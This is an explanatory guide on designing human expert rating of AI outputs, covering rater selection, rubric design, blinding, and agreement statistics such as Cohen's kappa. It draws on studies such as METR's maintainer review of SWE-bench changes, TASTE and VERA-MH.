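A kappa of 0.80 means that the two raters largely agreed, but a clinician might still have disagreed with both, since two laypeople can misread a criterion in the same way. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that clinically trained raters might make the labels more valid, and they plan to use them in future. A cheaper precaution would be to have a clinician independently label a random subset of the replies. At the clinic's price of $5 a reply, 30 would cost $150.

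Some criteria are easier to hand over to automated judges than others. The majority vote of the three automated judges matched the human labels almost perfectly on whether a reply failed to recommend professional help, with a kappa of 0.97. On whether it embellished a delusion, the kappa was only 0.34, which Reese and colleagues attribute to the abstractness of the criterion. They also cite an earlier study in which two human raters reached 0.96 using yes-or-no questions specific to each test message. More specific questions are easier for raters to answer, but someone has to write new ones for every case. The clinic could use general criteria for most drafts and have its doctors judge only the abstract criteria.

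### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

Software development lets us measure unusually directly what an expert's final approval adds to automatic tests. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects, and an AI agent solves a problem if its code passes a set of tests. In practice, a proposed change (a pull request, or PR) also has to satisfy a maintainer, one of the people who decide what enters the project. METR, which evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects review 296 AI-written changes for *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). It didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each one.

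The maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Many of their objections concerned code quality, such as verbose code or a failure to follow the project's conventions. Others concerned more serious functional bugs that the tests had missed, where the change broke other parts of the software or didn't fix the problem.

METR also checked the reviewers by giving them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes approved scores 50%. After this correction, the maintainers' approval rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test score, compared with 35 points before it. The 11-point difference came from the maintainers' own strictness or inconsistency, and a team that didn't correct for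 it would have wrongly attributed it to the tests.

Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that tests from open-source projects may reject valid solutions, because their writers meant them to check one particular change. This was rare in METR's study. The maintainers looked at 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found valid code for only one problem. But people had already screened unfair tests out of SWE-bench Verified, so a benchmark without that screening could reject valid solutions more often.

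An earlier METR post, from 2025, found an even wider gap between passing tests and being ready to merge on harder tasks. One model attempted 18 tasks whose human solutions averaged over 500 lines, compared with about 17 lines in the later study. It passed the tests on 38% of them, but none of its solutions could be merged without changes. METR's own staff reviewed the code and knew that an AI had written it, so the later study is better evidence.

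Both studies gave the models a single attempt, while a human developer usually gets comments and tries again. The newest model in the 2026 study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may satisfy maintainers more often. But a gap between benchmarks and acceptance in real work remains. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None of them met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

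### TASTE and the limits of expertise

A maintainer who reviews code can compare it with a working project and established conventions. An expert judging a research proposal has much less to compare it with, because nobody has carried out the research yet. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well experienced AI safety researchers agree about such proposals and whether AI models can predict their preferences.

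They recruited ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Four researchers scored each set of three from 1 to 5 and stated how confident they were. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues checked each researcher's preferences against those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had taken no part in the discussion. The agreement rates were:

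| Researcher's stated confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Overall, the experts agreed hardly more often than the 50% expected by chance, and discussion didn't help. Agreement was clearly above chance only for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after a discussion, which made up 65 of the 353 comparisons. When Baig and colleagues also required a gap of at least two points between the scores, agreement rose to 83%, though on fewer than 20 comparisons.

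The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that passed both filters. Many pairs combine proposals written for different questions, which gave the researchers more pairs to choose from. A held-out human, meaning a researcher scored against someone else's labels, has an estimated accuracy of 77% on these pairs. Because the benchmark includes only pairs where one expert was sure and saw a wide difference, 77% is not a good estimate of how accurate the same people would be on unfiltered pairs.

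The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, and the other models' scores were within the range that guessing could produce. The margin of error on Fable 5's score is somewhat more than ten points either way, because there were only 92 pairs and some proposals appear in up to ten of them. Models released after Fable 5, such as Anthropic's Opus 5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, didn't score higher.

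The models made some of their errors because they concentrated on how well a proposal answered its question, although the rubric instructed both them and the researchers not to. Removing the question raised the models' accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs whose proposals addressed the same question.

The researchers may not have had a fair chance either. They had 90 minutes for the first scoring of 15 proposals, or six minutes each, and a commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. The labels also record what researchers preferred, and nobody has run the projects to see which would have succeeded. A model's answer that differs from the label could therefore conceivably be right.

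The 53% result is more useful for a team that uses experts. An expert will give a confident-looking score to almost any output, and you can't tell from the score alone whether another expert would have given the same one. Asking for a confidence rating takes a few seconds per output and, at least in TASTE, helped identify the judgments that other experts would share.

### One deciding expert or a panel

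Husain and Shankar think most small and medium-sized companies should appoint a single domain expert, whom they call a "benevolent dictator", to decide what counts as good. This might be a psychologist for a mental health chatbot or a lawyer for a tool that analyses legal documents. The expert can take advice but makes the final decision, which spares the team long arguments about labels. They add on hamel.dev that if a company feels it needs five experts to judge one interaction, its product may be trying to do too much.

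This works best when the company is free to choose the standard. If the clinic's medical director wants replies to be brief and to use first names, those replies aren't wrong because a second doctor prefers a formal style. It also suits the early weeks of a project, when the criteria change often and a panel would have to meet after each change.

Using a single expert avoids conflicts between raters, but other experts may still disagree. If the medical director alone decides which cases of sore calves are urgent, nobody will find out whether half the clinic's doctors would decide differently. An automated judge tuned to the director's labels would then repeat the director's habits across thousands of drafts, and its high agreement with those labels would look like accuracy.

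How much a panel improves on one expert depends on why experts disagree. If three doctors each label 90% of replies correctly and their mistakes are independent, the majority label will be right 97% of the time. If each doctor is right only 60% of the time, the majority label will be right 65% of the time, though the panel costs three times as much as one doctor. If all three learned the same outdated rule, they will make the same mistakes when they apply it, and a majority vote won't correct them.

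Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions and sorted the disagreements by cause. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A colleague can correct both. But 23% came from different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would generalise, and 21% came from researchers weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently. A vote on such questions shows which opinion is more common among those voting.

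A panel is therefore worth its cost when a mistake could cause serious harm, when the product covers several specialties or cultures, or when the team wants outsiders to accept a published claim about quality. hamel.dev makes an exception for some larger organisations and for products that span several domains, and recommends that raters label the same examples independently before they talk. If a company sells the assistant to 50 hospitals, one doctor's preferences can't settle what counts as a good reply for all of them.

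TASTE's labels fall between the two positions. Each is the preference of one confident researcher, formed after talking to a colleague and tested against two others. The clinic could copy this cheaply by letting its medical director decide the labels while a second doctor independently labels one reply in ten. If the two rarely disagree, the director can continue labeling alone. If they often disagree about urgent symptoms, the clinic needs more doctors to label those replies, but the director can still judge tone alone.

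### Vetting the raters

A professional licence shows that someone can practise medicine, but it is weak evidence that they will read their fortieth draft of the afternoon carefully. The physicians in the simulated inbox were fully qualified, and nearly all of them let an error through. A work sample tests the relevant skill directly. The clinic could give each candidate a set of drafts containing ten planted errors and accept those who find at least eight. A candidate who catches 90% of errors would pass 93% of the time, and one who catches 60% would pass 17% of the time. With five errors and a pass mark of four, the weaker candidate would pass 34% of the time. The set also needs plenty of good drafts, or candidates could pass by flagging everything.

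Raters' work can get worse after they are hired, so pay can include an incentive for care. METR paid its maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if their peers judged their reviews to be high-quality. The bonus gives reviewers a reason to explain their verdicts well, though it might also discourage correct but unpopular ones.

The expert's specialty should match the output. METR's maintainers reviewed code only from projects they maintained. The researchers in TASTE sometimes scored AI safety proposals outside their own areas of expertise, and Baig and colleagues recommend that future studies organise the work around narrower areas. At the clinic, a message about a newborn's rash should go to someone who treats newborns. The expert doesn't always need to be the most senior person. hamel.dev gives the example of AnkiHub, which hired fourth-year medical students instead of general-purpose annotators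 to evaluate a system that answers from medical material.

hamel.dev is sceptical of sending the work to an outside firm. External raters lack the product knowledge that a rubric can't fully contain, and the people who build the system stop seeing its failures. It accepts outsourcing for mechanical tasks, such as identifying phone numbers, and for work like translation that doesn't depend on knowing the product. Hiring an outside specialist to serve as the team's own expert is also fine, as AnkiHub did.

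A well-qualified rater can still have an interest in the result. The doctor who persuaded the clinic to buy the assistant may want its drafts to pass, while a nurse who expects it to replace colleagues may want them to fail. These interests can affect borderline cases even when both raters are honest. The clinic can reduce the problem by mixing in replies that clinicians wrote themselves and hiding who wrote which, as METR did with code. It should also leave the final approval to someone who won't be blamed if the release is late. Helping to design the test can also influence a rater's judgment. Reese and colleagues plan to use clinical raters who have had no earlier part in the project.

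Raters may also hand the task to a chatbot. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues (2023) estimated that around 30% of crowd workers used an LLM for a summarising task when the instructions didn't mention it. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the share by about half. Rating a reply takes less writing than summarising a text, so raters may be less tempted, but chatbots have improved a lot since then. Applicants for skilled positions do it too. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* describes a test of research judgment that about 394 applicants to an AI safety fellowship took in 2026. One of the test's possible results was "Cheated", for applicants who had misused AI tools.

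The usual safeguards against careless raters offer little protection against raters who use chatbots. For *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), Sean Westwood built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of its attention checks, which are questions meant to expose people who aren't reading. A chatbot may also find the clinic's planted errors. If it does, the clinic could unknowingly pay $100 an hour for an AI's opinion, then check its automated judge against another model's labels instead of a human's. Patients' messages may also end up on a server the clinic doesn't control. For labels that matter, the clinic can have raters work on its own computers with outside chatbots blocked, and occasionally ask each rater to explain a recent verdict in conversation.

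## Designing the rating task

If the only question on a rating form is "Is this reply good?", two careful doctors can give the same reply opposite ratings. One may judge the medical advice while the other judges the tone. Hiring better doctors wouldn't help, because the question doesn't specify what to judge.

The question to ask raters depends on the decision the clinic has to make. If the clinic is choosing between the current assistant and a new version, raters should compare the two, and faults they share don't affect the choice. If it is deciding whether the assistant may draft replies about urgent symptoms at all, a comparison won't help, because the better assistant may still be dangerous. Before anyone rates a draft, the clinic should write down the decision and the result that would change it. If no result would stop the release, the clinic doesn't need to pay for the evaluation.

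### Criteria that a rater can observe

Commey breaks vague requirements into specific ones, using the example of a support chatbot that should be "helpful" and "accurate". Helpful might mean that a reply avoids jargon and gives next steps the customer can act on. Accurate might mean that the retrieved documents support every claim, that dates and numbers match those in the documents, and that the chatbot declines to answer when the documents don't contain enough information. A rater who fails a reply on one of these points can usually say exactly what is wrong with it.

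At the clinic, "the reply is safe" needs the same treatment. Suppose a patient writes that one calf has been sore and swollen since a long flight, and the assistant drafts: "I'm sorry your calf is sore and swollen. It's probably a strain, so try some gentle stretches, and message us if it still hurts next week."

| Criterion | A draft fails if | This draft |
|---|---|---|
| Picks up warning signs | The patient reports a symptom on the clinic's urgent list and the draft doesn't mention it | Passes, since it mentions the swelling |
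| Asks for missing facts | The urgency depends on something the patient hasn't said and the draft doesn't ask about it | Fails, since it doesn't ask about breathlessness |
| Directs the patient to care in time | It gives a later deadline than the urgent list does, or none | Fails, since next week is too late |
| Leaves diagnosis to clinicians | It names or rules out a cause that no clinician has confirmed | Fails on "probably a strain" |
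| Fits the patient's record | It recommends something that an illness, allergy or medicine in the record rules out | Passes, if nothing in the record rules out stretching |

The first three criteria are adapted from a rubric for chatbots that talk to people at risk of suicide. The rubric, tested by Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, covers whether the chatbot detects a possible risk, confirms it and guides the user to human care. The clinic's form should also have a box for any other danger.

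### Pass/fail, scores or the better of two

hamel.dev recommends pass/fail labels over scores from 1 to 5. Raters disagree about where a 3 ends and a 4 begins, and they retreat to the middle to avoid a hard decision. Pass/fail is also faster. A team that wants to see gradual progress can count separate checks, such as four out of five expected facts.

The guide adds that scores need larger samples to reveal a difference, but this is true only if raters use the numbers inconsistently. When raters use them consistently, pass/fail loses information that scores would capture. For example, the pass rate wouldn't change if the clinic's drafts improved from barely acceptable to excellent.

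Raters may use a scale inconsistently, though. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), as part of a larger experiment, three people scored 54 pieces of work for each of three tasks on scales from 1 to 5. The average correlation between two raters was 0.39 for images that they compared with a target picture, and only 0.23 for acronyms meant to be funny. The rubric described only the scores 1 and 5, so raters had to decide for themselves what 2, 3 and 4 meant.

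It helps to describe every point on a rating scale. *Play Favorites* (2025) uses a five-point scale for completeness that runs from none of the necessary information to all of it, with "less than half" and "most" in between. But the middle option, 3, can mean either that the answer has about half the information or that the right amount is unclear. A separate "can't tell" option would distinguish the two cases.

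Raters often agree more when they choose the better of two replies than when they score each one, according to Commey, because choosing is a simpler mental task. A doctor who can't decide whether a reply's tone deserves a 3 or a 4 can probably say which of two replies is kinder. But the choice doesn't show whether either reply is acceptable, and a single overall preference may hide that one reply is friendlier and the other safer. Comparing many versions also adds to the cost, because there are more pairs to rate.

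A rating task can combine the methods. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) showed raters two outputs at a time but had them rate each one separately. They based this on earlier research in which raters agreed best when they saw several outputs for the same input and gave each its own score.

Pass/fail ratings suit the clinic's five safety criteria, which determine whether a draft may go out. Choosing the better of two suits tone, when the clinic is deciding between versions that have both passed on safety. Scores from 1 to 5 are worth using only if the clinic can describe what each number means.

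### Hiding the source and shuffling the order

Raters shouldn't know which system wrote a draft, because what they have heard about a system influences what they think of it. Morabito and colleagues measured this with 162 people who each used a chatbot for three tasks. An introductory page named the model and gave its capability scores, but for two-thirds of the participants it described a better or worse model than the one they used. For example, some people who used GPT-3.5 read that it was GPT-5.

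Before using the model, people who expected too much of it rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, while people who expected too little rated it at 4.79. Using the model narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The quality of the finished work depended on the actual model, and the model's description had no significant effect on it.

The quality of participants' work had no detectable effect on how their opinion of the model changed, with standardised coefficients of –0.01 and 0.11 on two questionnaires. Whether the model had met their expectations mattered much more, with coefficients of 0.47 and 0.50. Part of this contrast may come from poor measurement, because an AI judge scored the work and its scores correlated only weakly with human ones, which would make quality look less important than it was. The participants were also using a chatbot rather than grading finished drafts.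 Still, their first ratings differed before they had seen any output, so a clinic that tells its raters an assistant is "much improved" influences their ratings before they begin.

Removing the system's name may not be enough. Morabito and colleagues point out that anonymity works only if people can't recognise the model from its output, and OpenAI's graders on GDPval sometimes could. The clinic can give both versions' drafts the same greeting, signature and layout. After raters finish, it can test the blinding by asking them to guess which of the two versions wrote each of 40 drafts. A rater guessing at random would get 26 or more right about 4% of the time. If raters do that well, the clinic should treat their preferences with suspicion.

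Each rater should also see the drafts in a different random order. If everyone rates the old version in the morning and the new one in the afternoon, tiredness will look like a difference between versions. In side-by-side comparisons, each version should appear on the left about half the time.

### From calibration to the final label

Before the real rating begins, the raters do a calibration round in which they separately label the same 20 or so drafts and compare their answers. For each disagreement, hamel.dev suggests asking which part of the rubric caused it and what rule would make the next decision clear. Two clinicians might disagree about whether "call us if it gets worse" directs the patient to care in time. They could decide that the phrase counts only if the draft says what "worse" means and how soon to call. They add that rule to the rubric, relabel the affected drafts, and repeat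 the exercise on new drafts, since they will remember the old ones. The practice drafts should not count towards the result.

In the real round, each rater works alone and can't see the others' labels. Otherwise a second rater may simply follow the first, and the clinic would pay for a second rating without getting an independent opinion. Raters also need everything relevant on one screen. At the clinic, that means the patient's message and record beside the draft, which should look the way the patient would see it.

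Raters' standards can drift even during a single project. To detect this, the clinic can slip in some drafts a second time to see whether each rater gives the same label, and compare raters with each other after every batch. If a discussion changes a rule partway through, someone has to relabel the earlier drafts it affects so that all the labels follow the same rule.

The last step is to adjudicate disagreements between raters. The clinic can take the majority label or let a senior clinician decide, and hamel.dev advises recording the reason. The clinic should also keep the original labels, because it can measure how often the raters agreed on their own only from those.

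### VERA-MH, a task that produced agreement

Bentley and colleagues followed most of these steps when validating VERA-MH, a benchmark in which an AI judge rates how safely chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. Before trusting the judge, they wanted to know whether clinicians using the same rubric would agree with one another, and whether the judge would agree with the clinicians.

Clinicians wrote ten user profiles that varied in suicide risk and in how openly the person would talk about it. Three AI models each played all ten users with each of three chatbots: GPT-4o, GPT-5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. This produced 90 conversations of at most 20 turns or 4,000 words each.

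Six licensed clinicians with 8 to 21 years of experience rated the chatbot conversations after training and calibration. A psychologist and two counsellors or family therapists rated each conversation independently, without knowing which chatbot it involved, and the researchers rotated the raters between conversations. The form had 30 items, each with brief guidance. The answers led to a rating on each of five dimensions: detecting risk, confirming it, guiding the user to human care, holding a supportive conversation and respecting the limits of AI. Each rating was best practice, suboptimal but with low potential for harm, high potential for harm, or not relevant. The most serious fault determined the rating, so good advice elsewhere did not offset a harmful sentence.

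The three clinicians' agreement was 0.77, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa. They rated 90 conversations on five dimensions, and all three agreed on 75% of the 450 ratings. The majority decided the rest, except for one three-way split, which the psychologist decided.

The judge, GPT-4o with the same items and instructions, reached an alpha of 0.81 against the clinicians' consensus. A majority vote is easier to match than a single person, so this doesn't show that the judge is more reliable than a clinician. When Bentley and colleagues counted the judge as one more rater alongside the clinicians, alpha was 0.76.

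Alpha was also a poor guide to which judge caught the most ratings of high potential for harm. Of the four models tried as judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest alpha against the consensus (0.82) but caught the smallest share of these ratings (77%). GPT-5.2 had an alpha of 0.78 and caught 85%. The differences in alpha were within the margin of error.

The form could have distorted the agreement figure because it automatically marked the other four dimensions "not relevant" when a clinician saw no sign of suicide risk in a conversation. Two clinicians who both saw no risk would count as agreeing five times, and a disagreement about risk could also count five times. The researchers therefore recalculated alpha without the last four dimensions for every conversation in which any rater had triggered this rule. In a separate check, they gave more weight to severe disagreements. The estimates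 ranged from 0.76 to 0.81, so the automatic ratings don't explain the result.

All six raters worked for Spring Health, the mental health company that developed VERA-MH, and one had helped write the user profiles. People who share an employer's training and risk policies may agree more than outsiders would, and recalculation cannot correct for that. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and recommend a further test with external clinicians.

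In 28% of the disagreements, one clinician chose "best practice" and the other "high potential for harm". Because the most serious fault decides the rating, a different answer to a single item can move a conversation from one extreme to the other. A clinic that copies this design should compare raters' answers item by item, since the overall rating won't show how little those answers differed.

Bentley and colleagues checked for drift after every 30 conversations and gave the raters general feedback. Alpha was 0.81 for the first 30, 0.78 for the first 60 and 0.77 for all 90, which they concluded was not a meaningful change. But each batch came from a different chatbot, so a drop in alpha could mean either that the raters had changed or that a chatbot was harder to rate. Reading many conversations with the same chatbot in a row might also help a rater recognise it. The clinic can avoid both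 problems by mixing versions within each batch.

### What factual criteria leave out

Agreement can be much higher than this. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) introduced a Google DeepMind benchmark of 200 professional tasks, such as turning charts and staffing records into a workbook that ranks departments. Each task has an average of 71 criteria that state what to look for, such as an expected value and how far the answer may be from it. For 50 of the tasks, three experts separately marked an AI model's work without knowing which model had produced it. Pairs of experts gave the same verdict on 99.8% of the criteria.

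Singh and colleagues expected near-unanimous agreement because the criteria are objective, factual checks. On GDPval, experts compared whole pieces of work and agreed only 71% of the time. The benchmarks have different tasks, and the MKA study used only the more heavily weighted criteria and dropped some repetitive passes. Even so, the size of the gap suggests that narrow questions remove most disagreement between experts.

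Some of that disagreement may only have moved to the stage where the criteria were written. One professional wrote the criteria for each task and a second reviewed the task. Other experts might have asked for a different analysis, but the agreement figure wouldn't reflect this because all three raters were checking the same list. A report could also satisfy 71 criteria and still leave its main finding until the last page.

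The clinic would get similar agreement on "the draft contains the emergency number". But a draft could pass with the number below three paragraphs about stretching. One remedy is to also ask a clinician an overall question, such as "Would you send this as it is?" Drafts that pass every factual criterion but fail this question show what the list of criteria is missing.

### Mistakes that raters share

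Raters can also agree because they have all made the same mistake. A confident tone can cause this. In 2023, Hosking and colleagues instructed models to answer either with authority or with caution, then had crowd workers mark the errors. The researchers also marked a sample themselves to estimate the true error rate. Crowd workers missed factual errors in general, and they missed more when the answer sounded confident. In a separate set of ratings, overall quality had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness. Those models are long out of date and the raters weren't specialists, but the weakness was in the readers, and newer models can sound just as confident.

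The clinic can guard against this by having raters check each medical claim against the record or a guideline before they give an overall verdict. It can also plant the same error in a confident draft and a hesitant one, show them to different raters, and compare how many in each group notice it.

Length has a similar effect. Tianle Li, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang adjusted the Chatbot Arena ranking for style in *Does Style Matter?* (2024) and found that length influenced votes more than any formatting feature they examined. A longer answer may really be more useful, so removing the whole effect of length would be wrong. Length can also vary with tone. Hosking and colleagues noticed that the cautious answers tended to be shorter and so contained fewer claims that could be false. If the clinic's new version writes longer drafts and wins, the clinic should check whether that version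 still wins among pairs of similar length.

First impressions can influence judgments on separate criteria. Hosking and colleagues included some answers that belonged to a different prompt, and told raters to judge factual accuracy regardless of the prompt. Raters still found more factual errors in these answers, even though being off topic doesn't make a statement false. At the clinic, a clumsy greeting could lower a draft's safety rating in the same way. Rating safety for the whole batch first and tone in a later session would make the two judgments more independent.

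Tired raters miss errors too, and if they are all tired, they will agree that bad drafts are fine. hamel.dev recommends giving people fewer examples so they have time to inspect each one. The right number depends on the task, but the clinic can find it by planting errors throughout each session. If raters catch nine out of ten planted errors in the first half hour and six out of ten in the second, sessions should last half an hour.

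### Showing raters an AI's opinion

An automated judge could fill in the form for a clinician to correct. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this approach in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* with 410 crowd workers, who labelled the themes in quotations from community conversations. Some saw labels suggested by an AI model and others saw none.

The suggestions didn't save time. On the main set of quotations, people took an average of 54 seconds per item without help and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions, although an extra question about the suggestions' usefulness may account for the difference. The suggestions also didn't reduce how often people failed questions that tested basic understanding. They made people more confident and changed the labels. The overlap between the majority's labels and GPT-4's rose from 40% without help to between 81% and 87% with it. One theme went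 from 4 occurrences in 200 quotations to 19.

This matters most when the human labels are used to test the model. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the human labels. It scored 0.47 against labels people made unaided and 0.79 against labels people made after seeing its suggestions. Raters also agreed with each other more. When the interface highlighted GPT-4's labels in advance, the five raters unanimously accepted 38% of them, compared with 8% when raters worked unaided. A clinic that saw only the figures from aided raters would think it had a good judge and consistent raters. The task was subjective and the raters weren't experts, so clinicians checking facts might be less swayed by the suggestions, but the clinic would have to test that.

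For factual questions, the effect depends on what raters see. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), crowd workers checked whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a confidence level. Different groups of workers saw different parts of this output, and the study focused on 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was low.

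Showing raters the search results and quotations raised their accuracy from 71% to 79% on sentences where the AI's verdict was right, and did no measurable harm where it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 84% or more where the AI was right. But it made raters significantly less accurate than unaided raters where the AI was wrong, and there was no significant benefit over all 280 sentences.

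In a later round, when the same pool of raters had more practice, their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75% to 83%. Seeing the evidence alone no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's full analysis, with its verdict and confidence, now lowered their accuracy. An aid that helps the clinic's new raters could therefore make its experienced raters less accurate.

The large saving in Jain and colleagues' study came from giving people fewer cases. The researchers accepted the AI's verdict wherever its confidence was above 62%, which left only 280 of 1,918 sentences for people to judge. Combining AI and human verdicts this way was right 89.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 80.6% for a majority vote of people. Accuracy reached 91.3% when the people also saw the evidence. The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on these same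 sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) proposes a different division of work, in which experts decide what information an answer should contain and the AI only looks for it in each output. The clinic's doctors could list what every reply about a swollen calf must include, and a model could search a thousand drafts for those points. Clinicians should not see the judge's verdict before they assign the reference labels that will be used to test it. If the clinic also wants them to consider the judge's reasons, it can show those reasons after each clinician has submitted a label, and save any change as a second label.

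## Measuring agreement between raters

Two clinicians who label the same drafts separately will disagree about some of them, and the clinic should know how often before it relies on their labels. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of drafts that both labeled the same way. It can be high even if the raters don't read the drafts. If two raters each pass nine drafts in ten at random, both will pass about 81% of the drafts and both will fail about 1%, so they will agree on about 82%.

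### Cohen's kappa

In 1960 Jacob Cohen proposed kappa, which corrects for the agreement two raters would reach by chance, given how often each uses each label. Suppose the two clinicians label 100 replies to routine messages and 100 replies to difficult ones.

| Outcome | Routine batch | Difficult batch |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass the reply | 80 | 45 |
| Both fail it | 5 | 40 |
| Only the first clinician passes it | 8 | 8 |
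| Only the second clinician passes it | 7 | 7 |

Kappa for the routine batch takes four steps:

1. The observed agreement is (80 + 5) / 100 = 0.85.
2. The first clinician passed 88 replies and failed 12. The second passed 87 and failed 13.
3. If they had kept those rates but labelled independently of each other, both would have passed 0.88 × 0.87 = 0.7656 of the replies and both would have failed 0.12 × 0.13 = 0.0156. The expected agreement is the sum, 0.7812.
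4. Kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.85 − 0.7812) / (1 − 0.7812) = 0.31.

Chance alone would produce 78% agreement, and the clinicians exceeded that by about 7 percentage points out of a possible 22. In the difficult batch, the agreement expected by chance is only 0.53 × 0.52 + 0.47 × 0.48 = 0.5012, so kappa is 0.3488 / 0.4988 = 0.70.

Kappa is negative when raters agree less often than chance predicts. The AI safety researchers in TASTE agreed on 53% of comparisons, where chance predicts 50%. Their agreement was 3 percentage points above chance out of a possible 50, which gives a chance-corrected agreement of 0.06.

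### Why rare failures lower kappa

The clinicians disagreed about 15 replies in each batch, but kappa for the routine batch is less than half of kappa for the other. Feinstein and Cicchetti called this combination of high agreement and low kappa a paradox in 1990, as Shankar and Bangdiwala recount in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (2014).

Kappa is 1 minus the ratio of actual disagreements to those expected by chance. When nearly every reply passes, few disagreements are expected by chance, so each actual one lowers kappa more. The expected number is about 22 in the routine batch and 50 in the difficult one. The 15 actual disagreements in each batch are 69% of the first figure and 30% of the second, so kappa is 0.31 for the routine batch and 0.70 for the difficult one.

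The low value also reflects that the two clinicians mostly failed different replies in the routine batch, which matters if the clinic wants them to find bad ones. At least one clinician failed 20 of the routine replies, but both failed only five of those. In the difficult batch, at least one failed 55 replies, and both failed 40 of those.

Kappa can be high even when failures are rare. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, describe two veterinary examiners who decided whether dogs' eyes were healthy enough for breeding. On 60 left eyes, they agreed 88% of the time, but kappa was 0.18. On 58 right eyes, each examiner rejected only 10% to 12%, yet they disagreed about only one eye and kappa was 0.91. When the researchers altered the left-eye data to make both labels about equally common, while keeping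 the same seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

AI evaluations often have lopsided labels, which can produce high percent agreement but low chance-corrected agreement, and researchers interpret this combination in opposite ways. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports percent agreement alongside chance-corrected measures because those measures can be low even when judges usually match, if nearly all the answers are the same. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) found high agreement but low kappa among three AI models on a question that all three nearly always answered "false". It attributes the high agreement to the imbalance and concludes that the models didn't agree about which cases should be "true".

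Scores from 1 to 5 can have the same problem. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) tested AI summaries of legal reasoning. Two annotators gave almost everything a 4 or 5, and small changes in a few scores could change kappa a lot, even pushing it below zero. In the same study, kappa was 0.91 for a count that varied more from case to case.

### What each side recommends

Kappa's critics have proposed replacements that stay closer to percent agreement. The simplest is the prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), which is twice the observed agreement minus 1 and ignores label frequencies. The statistician Kilem Gwet's AC1 keeps kappa's formula but replaces the expected agreement with 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share of passes. Gwet assumed that raters guess on only some items and that heavily lopsided labels are a sign of little guessing. Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer the B-statistic.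 Its numerator is the square of the joint passes plus the square of the joint fails, and its denominator is the product of the two raters' pass totals plus the product of their fail totals. For the routine batch, that is (80² + 5²) / (88 × 87 + 12 × 13) = 0.82.

An older proposal is to report agreement on each label separately. Agreement on fails is twice the number of items both raters failed, divided by the total number of fail labels they gave. In the routine batch, that is 10 / 25, or 40%.

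| Measure | Routine batch | Difficult batch |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.31 | 0.70 |
| PABAK | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| AC1 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| B-statistic | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Agreement on passes | 91% | 86% |
| Agreement on fails | 40% | 84% |

The two sides disagree about what a good measure should do when the raters never agree on the rare label. Shankar and Bangdiwala consider a table with 90 joint passes, no joint fails and five replies split each way. Kappa is −0.05, while AC1 and the B-statistic are both about 0.89. They count this in favour of the newer measures because 0.89 is close to the observed agreement of 90%. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, use a similar table with 80 joint passes, no joint fails and ten replies split each way. The raters never fail the same reply, so their agreement is the lowest possible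 for two raters who each fail ten replies. Kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76, and Vach and Gerke count this against AC1. They also point out that 2p(1 − p) is the probability that two independent raters with the same pass rate disagree, so AC1 compares observed agreement with expected disagreement.

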